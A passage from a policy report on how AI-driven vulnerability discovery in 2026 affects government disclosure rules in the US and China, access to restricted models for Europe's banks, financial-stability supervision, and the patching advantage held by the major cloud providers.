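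The US government has exploited vulnerabilities since at least the 1990s. According to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, agencies had no common procedure until 2010 for deciding whether to exploit a flaw or disclose it. Before then, the director of the NSA decided whether to disclose the flaws that agency found.

The US government now uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. "Equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The charter that the White House published in November 2017 covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. An agency that finds one submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret, and the other agencies say whether they agree. If they disagree, a board with members from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Treasury, Commerce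 and Homeland Security decides. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how valuable it is for intelligence, and what would happen to American companies and foreign relations if the government's use of it became known. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision each year. The NSA administers the process.

The charter makes no exception for AI, so a flaw that the NSA discovered with Mythos would go through this process. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that the process does not cover flaws that outsiders report through CISA's disclosure programme. CISA may publish such a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, if the vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable.

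The executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and help distribute patches. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, criticised the order for not specifying how flaws found by the models would reach the people who could fix them.

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in July. Its industry and government engineers check reports, remove duplicates and decide which flaws to fix first. They also planned to use Mythos to search for vulnerabilities, an official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Trump administration had forced Mythos offline a month before the clearinghouse opened.

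Gold Eagle discloses flaws through the same platform as CISA's existing programme, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). That suggests Gold Eagle's reports are also exempt from the equities process, although CISA's exemption predates Gold Eagle and refers to reports collected under CISA's own policy. A clear exemption would stop the agencies from voting to keep a reported flaw secret, but it would not by itself forbid an intelligence agency from using the flaw before the patch was ready.

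A company has to decide whether to trust the government with an unfixed flaw. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report voluntarily. He worried more about legal trouble for the companies than about espionage. A 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they share certain security information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. An official told The Record in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law.

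AI affects both the risk and the benefit of keeping a software flaw secret, and both effects favour disclosure. The older estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secret flaws each year implies a 16% chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within three years. If AI raised the annual chance to 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the three-year chance would be 88%. A government that kept a flaw secret would then leave its own country's systems exposed in return for a short period of spying. AI also makes replacement flaws easier to find, so an intelligence agency loses less by giving one up.

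Intelligence agencies could respond by keeping each flaw for a few months and constantly replacing old flaws with new ones. They would gain less from any one flaw but might have many more of them. A board that reviews its decisions once a year could hardly keep up. The process would need much shorter review cycles, and probably automatic disclosure of any flaw that a publicly available model can find, because a rival can find it with the same model.

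### China's reporting law and draft export controls

Chinese law gives the state early knowledge of flaws that companies find in their own products. Under the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, a vendor that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's vendor. A Chinese researcher can therefore report a flaw in Windows to Microsoft, but can't share it with a foreign security firm before it is published.

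The official purpose is to get flaws fixed, and the regulations require vendors to do so promptly. But two days is almost always too short to write, test and distribute a patch, so the ministry normally learns of a flaw while users are still exposed. If intelligence officers can see the reports, they can use some of the flaws before users are protected. While the American process covers flaws that the government itself discovers or acquires, the Chinese rule gives the state a steady supply of flaws that private companies have paid to find.

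AI makes this law more powerful without any change to its wording. If a Chinese company uses a capable model to find ten times as many flaws in its products, it must send the ministry ten times as many reports, which the ministry would then also have trouble triaging.

The United States and China also acquire flaws in different ways. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) found that US agencies favour large contractors and demand extremely reliable, stealthy exploits, which raises prices. China uses shorter contracts and spreads them more widely, and its operators keep using flaws after they become public. AI that turns patches into exploits within hours suits the Chinese approach particularly well. By making exploits cheaper to write, it also reduces the advantage US agencies have bought at high prices.

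On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order of June had covered such remote use. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

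The draft matters to defenders elsewhere because the best open-weight models come from China. It exempts technology that a developer has already made public, so a maintainer who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it. Exports of new open-source technology would get simplified licensing, but officials could still delay or refuse a release, so defenders abroad can't count on getting future models.

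### Europe and other allies

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had reportedly joined Glasswing by early June 2026, but new members could not use a model until they met Anthropic's security requirements. Reports about access may refer to either Mythos Preview or the newer Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to only a few partners on 9 June. If ENISA was one of them, it had Mythos 5 for three days.

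The order of 12 June took effect at 11:21 p.m. Brussels time. Anthropic said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so an organisation already using Mythos Preview should have been able to continue. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing when its international partners could use Mythos 5. ENISA could therefore have been a member of the project throughout June and still had no access to the project's strongest model at the end of the month.

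In its July 2026 action plan, the EU promised a blueprint for access to such models. The blueprint could give European agencies a common way to apply for access and to decide which operators should get it first. It could also commit them to security standards that would address some of the US government's concerns about leaks. But it can't make an American company disobey a US order, so Europe would also need an agreement with the US government.

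The United States has good reasons to want control. A model that finds flaws in everybody's software can harm people who have no relationship with its developer, and a developer under commercial pressure may underestimate the danger. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. Officials may also have secret intelligence about attackers that they can't share with the developer.

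Anthropic accepts much of this. In its June statement, it supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to an order that gave no details and was based on a bypass it considered minor. A legal process with published criteria and a right of appeal would take longer than sending a letter, and the delay would be harmful if a model were already helping attackers. A law could address this by allowing a suspension of a few days, after which the government would have to present evidence to a judge or an independent body.

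Even a fair American process may give little weight to foreign defenders' losses. Suppose a European power company is halfway through checking 200 suspected flaws when an order removes its access. Attackers who rely on other models can carry on, but the company has to wait or start again with a weaker tool. Its own government can't reverse the order and may not know the reason for it. The June order gave no time to finish urgent work and made no exception for allies. It even applied to staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

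A general exemption for allies would have risks too. An attacker could gain access to the model through one badly protected account in an allied country, and the US government has less power to inspect a foreign company than a domestic one. A narrower exemption could cover named organisations that had already passed a security review, as Lutnick's second letter did for American partners two weeks after the first. If the government had drawn up a list of reviewed organisations in advance, including some in allied countries, those organisations could have kept their access throughout.

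Allied governments can also prepare for the next interruption by paying for a second supplier, keeping records of findings in a form another model can use, and testing an open-weight model before they need it. None of these steps fully replaces the strongest model, and the second supplier is likely to be American too. An open-weight model running on a government's own computers is the only one of these options that a foreign government can't cut off, which gives even close allies of the United States a reason to learn to work with Chinese open-weight models.

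## What does this mean for banks and the financial system?

AI that finds software flaws quickly is a bigger danger to banks than to most businesses, because banks share much of their software, owe one another same-day payments and depend on their customers' trust. By the spring of 2026, large US banks were using Claude Mythos Preview to search their systems for flaws, but euro area banks had no access to it. The European Central Bank (ECB) told the banks it supervises to prepare anyway, and in early December it was still reviewing their plans.

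### Why banks are a special case

Many banks still use old software for basic tasks such as keeping accounts. Its designers often gave little thought to security, which makes the software hard to improve, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. An AI model can search both old and new code for flaws, but the supplier of an old system may have stopped issuing updates, and a bank may need years to replace it.

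An outage at one bank can also cause trouble at banks whose own software works, because banks rely on each other to pay on time. Suppose a faulty update stops one bank from paying another the €50 million it owes by the end of the day. If the second bank planned to use that money to pay a third, that payment may be late too. Other banks may then hold back their own payments until they know the cause, even though neither of the first two banks has made a bad loan or suffered an attack.

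Customers may also respond to repeated outages by withdrawing their money. Banks lend out most of what people deposit, so even a sound bank would struggle if a large share of its customers wanted their money back at once. The ESRB fears that repeated outages could trigger "irrational responses", such as moving money abroad. Customers can also have rational reasons to leave. For example, a small firm that has to pay wages on Friday may need a bank whose payments don't keep failing. Reassurance won't do much to stop that kind of run, because the bank has to show that its systems work.

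These pressures make it hard to choose between patching quickly and testing carefully. Regulations require banks to test and assess changes before making them. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) says that if too many critical patches arrive at once, banks could have to either leave known flaws open or cut their testing and risk an outage. The ESRB cites estimates that CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which caused widespread outages, cost Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, more than $5 billion.

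Banks normally rank flaws by risk, so staff must assess each one against the bank's own systems. Epoch AI counted about five times as many serious published flaws in October 2026 as in an average month of 2025. If workloads rose by as much, a team that can assess 50 critical patches a month and usually receives 20, for example, would receive 100, and its backlog would grow by 50 each month. Leaving the less serious flaws until last is not entirely safe, because attackers can combine several of them into one serious attack.

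### Twenty banks and one component

Concentration risk is the danger that many organisations fail together because they rely on the same few suppliers or components. If twenty banks each have their own software and an independent 1% chance of being unable to make payments on a given day, the chance that all twenty fail that day is 0.01^20, or 1 in 10^40. If they all need the same component to make payments, and it has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, they fail together about one day in a hundred.

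| Software used by the twenty banks | Average failures per day | At least five banks fail | All twenty fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent systems | 0.2 | Once in about 2,000 years | Practically never |
| Two components, ten banks on each | 0.2 | About 2 days in 100 | 1 day in 10,000 |
| One shared component | 0.2 | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 100 |

The average number of failures is the same in every row. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would find a 1% risk at each and could miss the difference between the rows. When one bank is down, its customers can often pay with a card from another, but not when all twenty are down. Dividing the banks between two components makes days with any failures twice as common but a total failure a hundred times rarer.

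Real banks fail much less often than this, and their failures are only partly linked. An attacker could also cause more harm than random failures would by saving an exploit for the shared component and using it on all twenty banks at once.

Sharing has advantages too. One patch can protect every bank, and a widely used component probably gets more scrutiny than twenty private ones. If sharing cut the daily risk of failure from 1% to 0.1%, each bank would fail a tenth as often. But all twenty would fail together about once every thousand days, which would almost never happen with independent systems. Sharing may therefore be best for each bank but not for the financial system.

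AI tools can create the same problem. Central Banking's *ECB warns against AI market concentration in financial services* reported ECB researchers' finding that relying on a few AI suppliers could make the financial system's operations more fragile. If all twenty banks check the shared component with the same model, they will tend to miss the same flaws, so twenty scans may find few more flaws than one.

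### Which banks could use Mythos?

In mid-May 2026, Burger and Becker of Reuters reported that large US banks with early access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had flagged. Their article did not establish how many of these an attacker could have used. Japan's three largest banks were likely to get access about two weeks later.

Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, said that euro area banks' lack of access made the problem worse. He said it was "not an excuse for inaction" and made preparation even more urgent. He wanted banks and their contractors to fix even minor flaws quickly instead of waiting for a later round of updates, as they usually had.

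Elderson's argument is good, because attackers don't need Anthropic's approval if they can get a similar model elsewhere. Three months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Euro area banks still got the fixes that others made to shared software, but they got no such help with their own code. Supervisors also lacked access to Mythos. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said the ECB was studying defences against attacks with the model without being able to use it.

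How access developed after that is less clear. According to the ESRB, the developers first served mainly US institutions, then those in a few other countries, and later some in the EU, though not in every member state. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models because of the US export order in June. Canepa, in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, reported for Reuters that euro area banks were still excluded on 7 July, a week after the US government lifted that order. Both accounts may be right, since the EU institutions that briefly had access may not have been banks.

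Euro area banks can now apply through Anthropic's vetting scheme, though they need its highest tier to run test attacks on interbank transfer systems. It remains unclear whether any has been approved.

Some banks in the euro area may have had help from their American parents. Pape (2026) noted in *ECB tells banks* that the ECB's demands also cover the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. If a parent used Mythos to repair software shared across the group, its European unit would benefit, while a French or German competitor under the same supervisor would not have that help.

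### What supervisors did

On 7 July, the ECB wrote to the 110 banks it supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, gave them until 31 October to submit a plan with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026).

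Buch told the banks to start with systems exposed to the internet, including the open-source components in them. They also had to prepare for more patches, improve their monitoring and check that their suppliers could keep up. Over the longer term, she wanted them to replace outdated technology or put extra protection around what they couldn't replace. She advised them to assume that attackers will get in, and to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. She also suggested that they rehearse for attacks through unknown flaws and for the loss of a supplier.

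This planning takes time from people who could be fixing flaws. The ECB therefore postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to adjust some inspections.

The ESRB published its warning on the same day as Buch's letter. It had judged the risk of a cyber incident that damages the whole financial system to be "severe" in June, up from "elevated", as the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) reported. The ESRB described three asymmetries that AI makes worse:

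- Attackers can use AI to cut their costs at once, but banks have to test their changes and wait for suppliers.
- Most leading developers are outside the EU, so other countries can influence which European banks get their models.
- Small banks pay many of the same fixed costs for tools and specialists as large ones, with less money to cover them.

The ESRB expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short to medium term, and defenders to gain more later. It acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited, so this forecast is an informed judgement. It is more concerned about small banks when they are closely connected to others. The system can usually cope if a small bank fails alone, but an attacker who gets into a payment service through a small bank may be able to reach much larger banks.

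The ESRB also wrote three scenarios to help authorities prepare, but did not assign them probabilities. In the mildest, criminals use AI to attack smaller banks, other financial firms and cryptocurrency businesses. Most of the banks suffer only minor losses, but the authorities have to take over one that is failing, and some cryptocurrency businesses go bankrupt. The more serious scenarios, which Canepa summarised, involve state-backed espionage and coordinated attacks on the payment, clearing and settlement systems that work out what financial firms owe one another and complete the transfers. False rumours could make such an attack worse by persuading people that their bank is about to fail.

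The Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve took a lighter approach than the ECB. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts." He wanted banks and officials to meet and share what they knew about flaws. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured a lighter touch for lower-risk uses of AI, but her speech was mainly about how banks should adopt AI and gives little indication of what the Federal Reserve would do about AI-assisted attacks. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that US regulators had set no formal expectations on such attacks by late May.

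With a deadline, every bank must answer, and the ECB can compare the answers and look for suppliers named in many of them. But a bank can write an excellent plan without fixing anything. Private meetings may get flaws fixed sooner if banks are willing to admit to them. The two approaches can be combined. Buch also asked banks to exchange information about vulnerabilities through secure channels.

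Supervisors often respond to system-wide risks by making banks hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In June, Buch (2026) told a member of the European Parliament that authorities had so far not considered the tools available for such risks to be the best response to cyber risk. This makes sense for capital, which can cover the losses from an attack but can't restart a payment system.

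International bodies have so far mostly issued warnings. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities from the major economies. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, published on 31 August, Bailey (2026) cautioned governments about the risks from frontier AI. In September, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026). The paper called frontier models a "game changer" for attackers because they reduce the skill, time and money that a sophisticated attack requires. Yong also saw significant opportunities for defenders to find flaws and respond to attacks faster.

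### What have the banks done since?

The ECB has not yet published results from the plans. In a speech in Paris on 7 December, Buch said it was still reviewing them and would share its findings and examples of good practice, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*.

The ECB's yearly assessment of banks found weaknesses in cyber security and technology at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The poor scores are more worrying than the 92%, because inspectors could find some weakness at almost any large organisation. The figures give some idea of where banks started, but they don't show whether banks improved after the July letter.

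HSBC has taken one of the most drastic steps. It stopped all non-mandatory changes to its systems and put all available technology resources into cyber defence until the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026). Stuart Riley, its chief information officer, said no particular incident had prompted the decision, which came amid warnings about AI and new threats to cryptography.

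A freeze like this gives staff time to install patches and reduces the number of other changes that could go wrong, but it works only for a short time. If the postponed changes include replacing old systems, a long freeze would delay one of the improvements banks most need.

### What can the EU demand of banks and their suppliers?

The ECB based its demands on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risks in finance. As the law firm Linklaters (2026) explained, a bank's board must approve a framework for managing these risks, and the bank must be able to detect threats and respond to incidents. DORA also specifies terms that banks must include in their contracts with technology suppliers. Under Buch's letter, banks remain fully accountable for the risks of any service they outsource.

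Supervisors can require the most important banks to undergo realistic test attacks, normally at least every three years. That interval looks long now that AI developers release stronger models every few months. A bank that passed a test in early 2026 has learned little about how it would cope with an attacker using GLM-5.3.

Banks must also keep a register of their technology suppliers. The register helps supervisors spot companies that many banks use, but the ESRB warned that it may miss suppliers further down the chain, including open-source components. For the compression library in the bank's payment service, the register would list the company that sold the service, but probably not the volunteer who maintains the library. The volunteer has no contract with the bank, so DORA's contract terms don't apply to them either.

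DORA gives the EU direct powers over suppliers that much of the financial sector depends on. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and financial markets, can designate such a supplier as critical. They can then demand information from it, inspect it, recommend changes, and fine it if it refuses to cooperate with their inquiries. The authorities have begun asking critical suppliers how they deal with AI-related cyber risks and will use the answers to plan further oversight, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*.

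The authorities' first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. Google Cloud and Microsoft, whose groups also develop AI, were on it because so many financial firms use their services. Anthropic and OpenAI were not, but they could qualify later if enough banks came to depend on their models for important work. More than 90% of the banks the ECB supervises already use some form of AI, and 85% use generative AI, the kind that produces text or code, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026).

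Designating Anthropic as a critical supplier under DORA would not give European banks access to Mythos, because DORA regulates the services a supplier provides to financial firms but does not oblige it to provide any. Designation could even lead to banks losing access, because national supervisors can, as a last resort, make them stop using a critical supplier's services if it ignores recommendations. As an American company, Anthropic would also still have to obey a US export order.

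The ESRB thought the EU's AI Act might help with some of its concerns, but the Act mainly sets conditions for models that developers choose to offer in Europe. The EU's planned blueprint for access is only guidance. The EU's strongest leverage is probably that Anthropic and OpenAI want European customers.

The ESRB has called for "adequate and proportionate access" for the EU and its member states. It warned that giving a model only to certain countries or types of institution would fragment the European financial market. If banks in one country could find flaws in their software months before those in another, customers might have a reason to move their money across the border.

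### Would basic security protect banks more than Mythos?

Many of the measures in Buch's letter are ordinary. Banks should know what systems they have, require a second proof of identity at login, limit what each account can do and keep full logs. Buch recommended AI tools where appropriate, but only after a bank had assessed their risks and with people overseeing them.

The attacks of autumn 2026 support this emphasis, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought good practice would have stopped nearly all the ones it saw. A bank that had to find out in October whether it used PHP needs a list of its software more than a better model for finding flaws.

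Suppliers are another reason to get the basics right. The ECB says suppliers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro area banks. A bank usually can't search a supplier's private code with Mythos, but it can limit which of its own systems the supplier can reach.

Finding more flaws is also of little use to a bank that can't fix them. If a team can apply 50 critical patches a month and already receives 100, a scan that adds another 30 will mostly lengthen the queue. The model could still help by ranking which flaws to fix first, or by drafting and testing the repairs.

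But a stronger model gives a bank a better chance of finding an unknown flaw in its own website or payment software before an attacker does, and basic security measures don't find such flaws. The basics also aren't always easy. Installing patches quickly is standard advice, but on an old accounting system it may be harder than running a scan with the most advanced AI.

Most banks should probably put basic measures first, because these limit the damage from many flaws, including those that no model has found. Large banks with a lot of private code and enough staff to repair it have the most to gain from also using Mythos. The ECB could test this by comparing the European units of US banks that used the model with similar banks that did not. It would need to count serious flaws fixed and successful attacks, and adjust for the US banks' often larger security budgets.

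## Do cloud providers gain control?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft gain control mainly over the delivery of fixes, because they can repair the software on their own servers without waiting for customers to act. A large share of the world's software runs on those servers. Businesses spent $143 billion on cloud infrastructure (rented computing power and storage) in the second quarter of 2026, and 67% of it went to these three companies (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*).

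### One company, several roles

| Role | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs other organisations' software | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Google Cloud | Azure |
| Maintains an operating system for servers | Amazon Linux | Container-Optimized OS | Windows |
| Sells approved customers access to Mythos Preview | Bedrock | Vertex AI | Foundry |
| Has its own AI system for finding or repairing flaws | AWS Security Agent | CodeMender | MDASH |
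| Develops its own AI models | Nova | Gemini | MAI |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft had access to Mythos Preview from the start as Glasswing partners. Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI.

Amazon is an especially clear example of a cloud provider with overlapping roles. In AWS's *Building AI defenses at scale*, the company described itself as Anthropic's primary cloud provider for developing models. It had already used Mythos Preview on its own critical code and given some customers early access. In December 2026 it also began offering OpenAI's security models. *AWS·오픈AI, 보안 AI 협력 강화⋯취약점 대응에 최대 2500만달러 지원* (최, 2026) reports that selected providers of essential services can get $50,000 each in AWS credits, up to a total of $25 million, which is enough for 500 organisations.

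AWS is also connecting OpenAI's Daybreak tools to its own security service, so that a customer can scan code, check its cloud settings and get advice on repairs in one place. The settings help show how serious a flaw is, for example by revealing whether strangers can send files to the bank's compression library. AWS already has those settings, while an outside security firm has to ask the bank for them.

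Selling a restricted model doesn't give a cloud provider the final say over who uses it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the model only as part of Glasswing, and Anthropic offered it directly as well as through all three clouds. An approved organisation can therefore keep the model if it changes provider, but changing provider doesn't get access for an organisation that Anthropic has refused.

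### How a provider repairs its servers first

Cloud customers usually run their programs in virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor divides each physical computer into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. The provider controls the hypervisor and can therefore repair it without touching anything the customers have installed.

On 4 July 2026, Linux developers released a fix for Januscape, a flaw that had been in KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, since 2010. When the flaw and a working exploit became public on 6 July, Google was already installing the fix on all its managed servers, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. It used live patching, which replaces faulty code while the system keeps running, so customers didn't have to restart their machines or do anything else.

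Many organisations with their own servers had to wait for a fix. Users of Cozystack, a platform for running a private cloud, depended on the Talos Linux distribution, which had no repaired version yet. Cozystack told them to apply a temporary protection immediately (*Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")*, 2026). EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, gave its sites until 15 July to patch, protect or switch off the affected services (*Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability*, 2026).

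Google may also have had a head start. It paid a $250,000 reward for the flaw, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Claimants have to report the flaw to Google, so the company probably knew about it before the public did. When Google announced another KVM flaw on 7 August, it had already repaired all its affected servers. It advised everyone else to install the fix as soon as their Linux distribution released one. Google's bulletin on the $250,000 flaw doesn't credit AI with the discovery, but owners of private servers would face the same wait for a fix if AI found a flaw.

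This advantage applies only to software the provider manages. After another kernel flaw, Copy Fail, became public in April, Google told customers to update the kernels inside their own virtual machines. If the bank installed its payment service on a rented virtual machine, it still has to update the compression library itself, but the provider does this if the bank buys a complete payment service that the provider runs.

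Managed services can also be slow to receive fixes when the provider depends on another supplier. In June, Google took two days to release fixes for critical flaws in containerd, a program that runs customers' applications, for machines using Google's own operating system. The fixes for machines using Ubuntu were not ready by then. For Fragnesia, a kernel flaw, 63 days passed between Google's announcement and the Ubuntu fix for its managed application service, and customers then had to install the new version. A provider that maintains both the servers and the operating system has one fewer supplier to wait for, which gives customers a reason to choose the provider's own system.

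### Are customers moving to managed services?

Microsoft's customers have a growing reason to leave patching to Microsoft. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 1,093 flaws in the company's November release and more than 5,100 since January. A year earlier the average was about 100 a month. Customers have more changes to test as a result, although one update can fix many flaws. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) explained that software on customers' own computers normally gets fixes once a month, while Microsoft updates its cloud services continuously, "often without customer action required".

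Many organisations were already falling behind in fixing flaws that attackers were known to have used. TechInformed cited data from the telecommunications company Verizon in which the median time to fix such a flaw completely had risen from 32 to 43 days. The data don't show that AI caused the increase.

There are no good public data on whether customers are moving to managed services because of patching. Spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter was 43% higher than a year earlier, but much of that growth came from demand for AI. According to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Google's share of the market in the third quarter was three percentage points higher than a year earlier, and Amazon's was three points lower. Those figures compare providers with each other and don't show why anyone gave up their own servers. A survey asking organisations that had moved whether patching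 was a reason would be more useful.

Cloud providers benefit if customers worry about patching, because they sell a way to avoid much of the work. In August, AWS, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter with OpenAI, Anthropic and about 100 other organisations warning that the time available to install fixes is shrinking, according to Ars Technica's *Why this month's Microsoft patch release is a doozy* (2026). The attempt to exploit PHP four days before its fix does support that warning.

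### Why shared servers raise the stakes

Customers who move to a public cloud usually share physical computers with strangers. University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* reported that an attacker with full control of one virtual machine, which anyone who rents one normally has, could take over or crash all the others on the same server. The attack worked only if the server let customers run virtual machines inside their own, so some servers were not exposed.

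On a bank's private server, an attacker would first have to break into one of the bank's virtual machines. In a public cloud, the attacker can rent a virtual machine instead, although it still has to run on the same physical computer as the bank's.

Using two providers may not remove this risk. Wilhelm (2021), a researcher at Project Zero, noted that almost all large cloud providers other than Azure relied on KVM. Two banks with different providers may therefore depend on the same component to keep strangers away from their data.

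Each of the 948 kernel flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited gave control of the machine the attacker was already using, not of the server beneath it, so the flaws are less dangerous here than they may seem. They are more dangerous where only containers separate programs. Containers are a lighter kind of isolation in which all the programs share one kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel can reach every program on it.

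Providers can also make mistakes in their own code that expose one customer to another. Between 22 June and 13 July 2026, Google disclosed at least three such mistakes. One leaked records of other customers' web requests, one let users download other customers' source code, and one could have let an attacker take over another customer's code repository. Google had dealt with all three on its side, so customers had nothing to install.

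### The Amazon outage of October 2025

An AWS outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 showed how far a fault at one provider can spread. The outage came from a fault, not an attack, in the Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres. The fault affected DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address, and AWS uses several copies of an automated program to keep the addresses current. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of the copies got in each other's way:

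1. One copy began to install a list of addresses but was unusually slow.
2. A second copy installed a newer list and started deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow copy replaced the newer list with its old one. It had checked that its list was current only before it began.
4. The second copy deleted the old list, which was now in use, and DynamoDB was left without an address.

The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to intervene. Customers could reach DynamoDB again in less than three hours, but the system that starts new virtual machines also depended on it. By then that system's backlog was too large for it to catch up, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

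Virtual machines that were already running stayed up, but many of the services around them did not. Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps failed, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. For about an hour and a half, some users of Amazon's Redshift database in every region couldn't run queries, because Redshift relied on a system in Virginia to check who they were.

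Amazon now combines language models with mathematical proof to search for race conditions, which are faults that appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) reported more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, for which Amazon had sent fixes to the maintainers. These were reliability faults, not vulnerabilities. Amazon also uses the method on DynamoDB, where it could make another race-condition failure less likely if it works well.

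### Can customers check the work?

The three providers have published few numbers about flaws AI has found in their own cloud services. AWS wrote that Mythos Preview had revealed "additional opportunities to strengthen our code", without giving a number.

Microsoft has released more detail, but mostly about Windows. Its MDASH system, which combines several AI models, found 16 of the 137 flaws fixed in May, according to Techzine's *Microsoft patches 137 vulnerabilities and deploys AI scanner*. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reported that four of the 16 were critical. A month earlier, a spokesperson had told CRN that the April release didn't reflect a significant rise in AI discoveries (*Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*). By November, Microsoft was crediting AI with helping to find the much larger number of flaws, but the total of 1,093 isn't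 broken down into AI and human discoveries.

Google's security firm Mandiant found more than 100 serious flaws in a company's source code in two days while investigating the code's theft, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. Google also sells CodeMender to cloud customers as a managed service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*.

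Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare, a smaller company that carries traffic for many websites, had used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. The three largest providers have far more code, so they have probably found at least as many.

Providers have reasonable grounds for publishing little about the flaws they fix, since customers have nothing to install and a detailed description might help attackers find similar flaws. But secrecy also prevents customers from finding out how long a flaw was open or whether anyone exploited it. Security Point Break (2026) noted that customers can do little beyond checking their logs and settings, and gave the example of a flaw in Power Pages, Microsoft's website-building service, which attackers exploited in 2025 before Microsoft fixed it. European financial supervisors can inspect the providers they have designated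 as critical, but most other customers have no one to do that for them.

### Better protected, but harder to leave

Central repair is probably still safer for most small organisations. A clinic with one technician can't watch for new flaws every night, test each fix and install it within hours. AWS argues that what it learns from protecting one customer helps it protect all of them, and a clinic has no comparable source of information. The provider won't always be faster, as the 63-day wait for Fragnesia shows, but unlike the clinic, it has engineers who work full-time on such problems.

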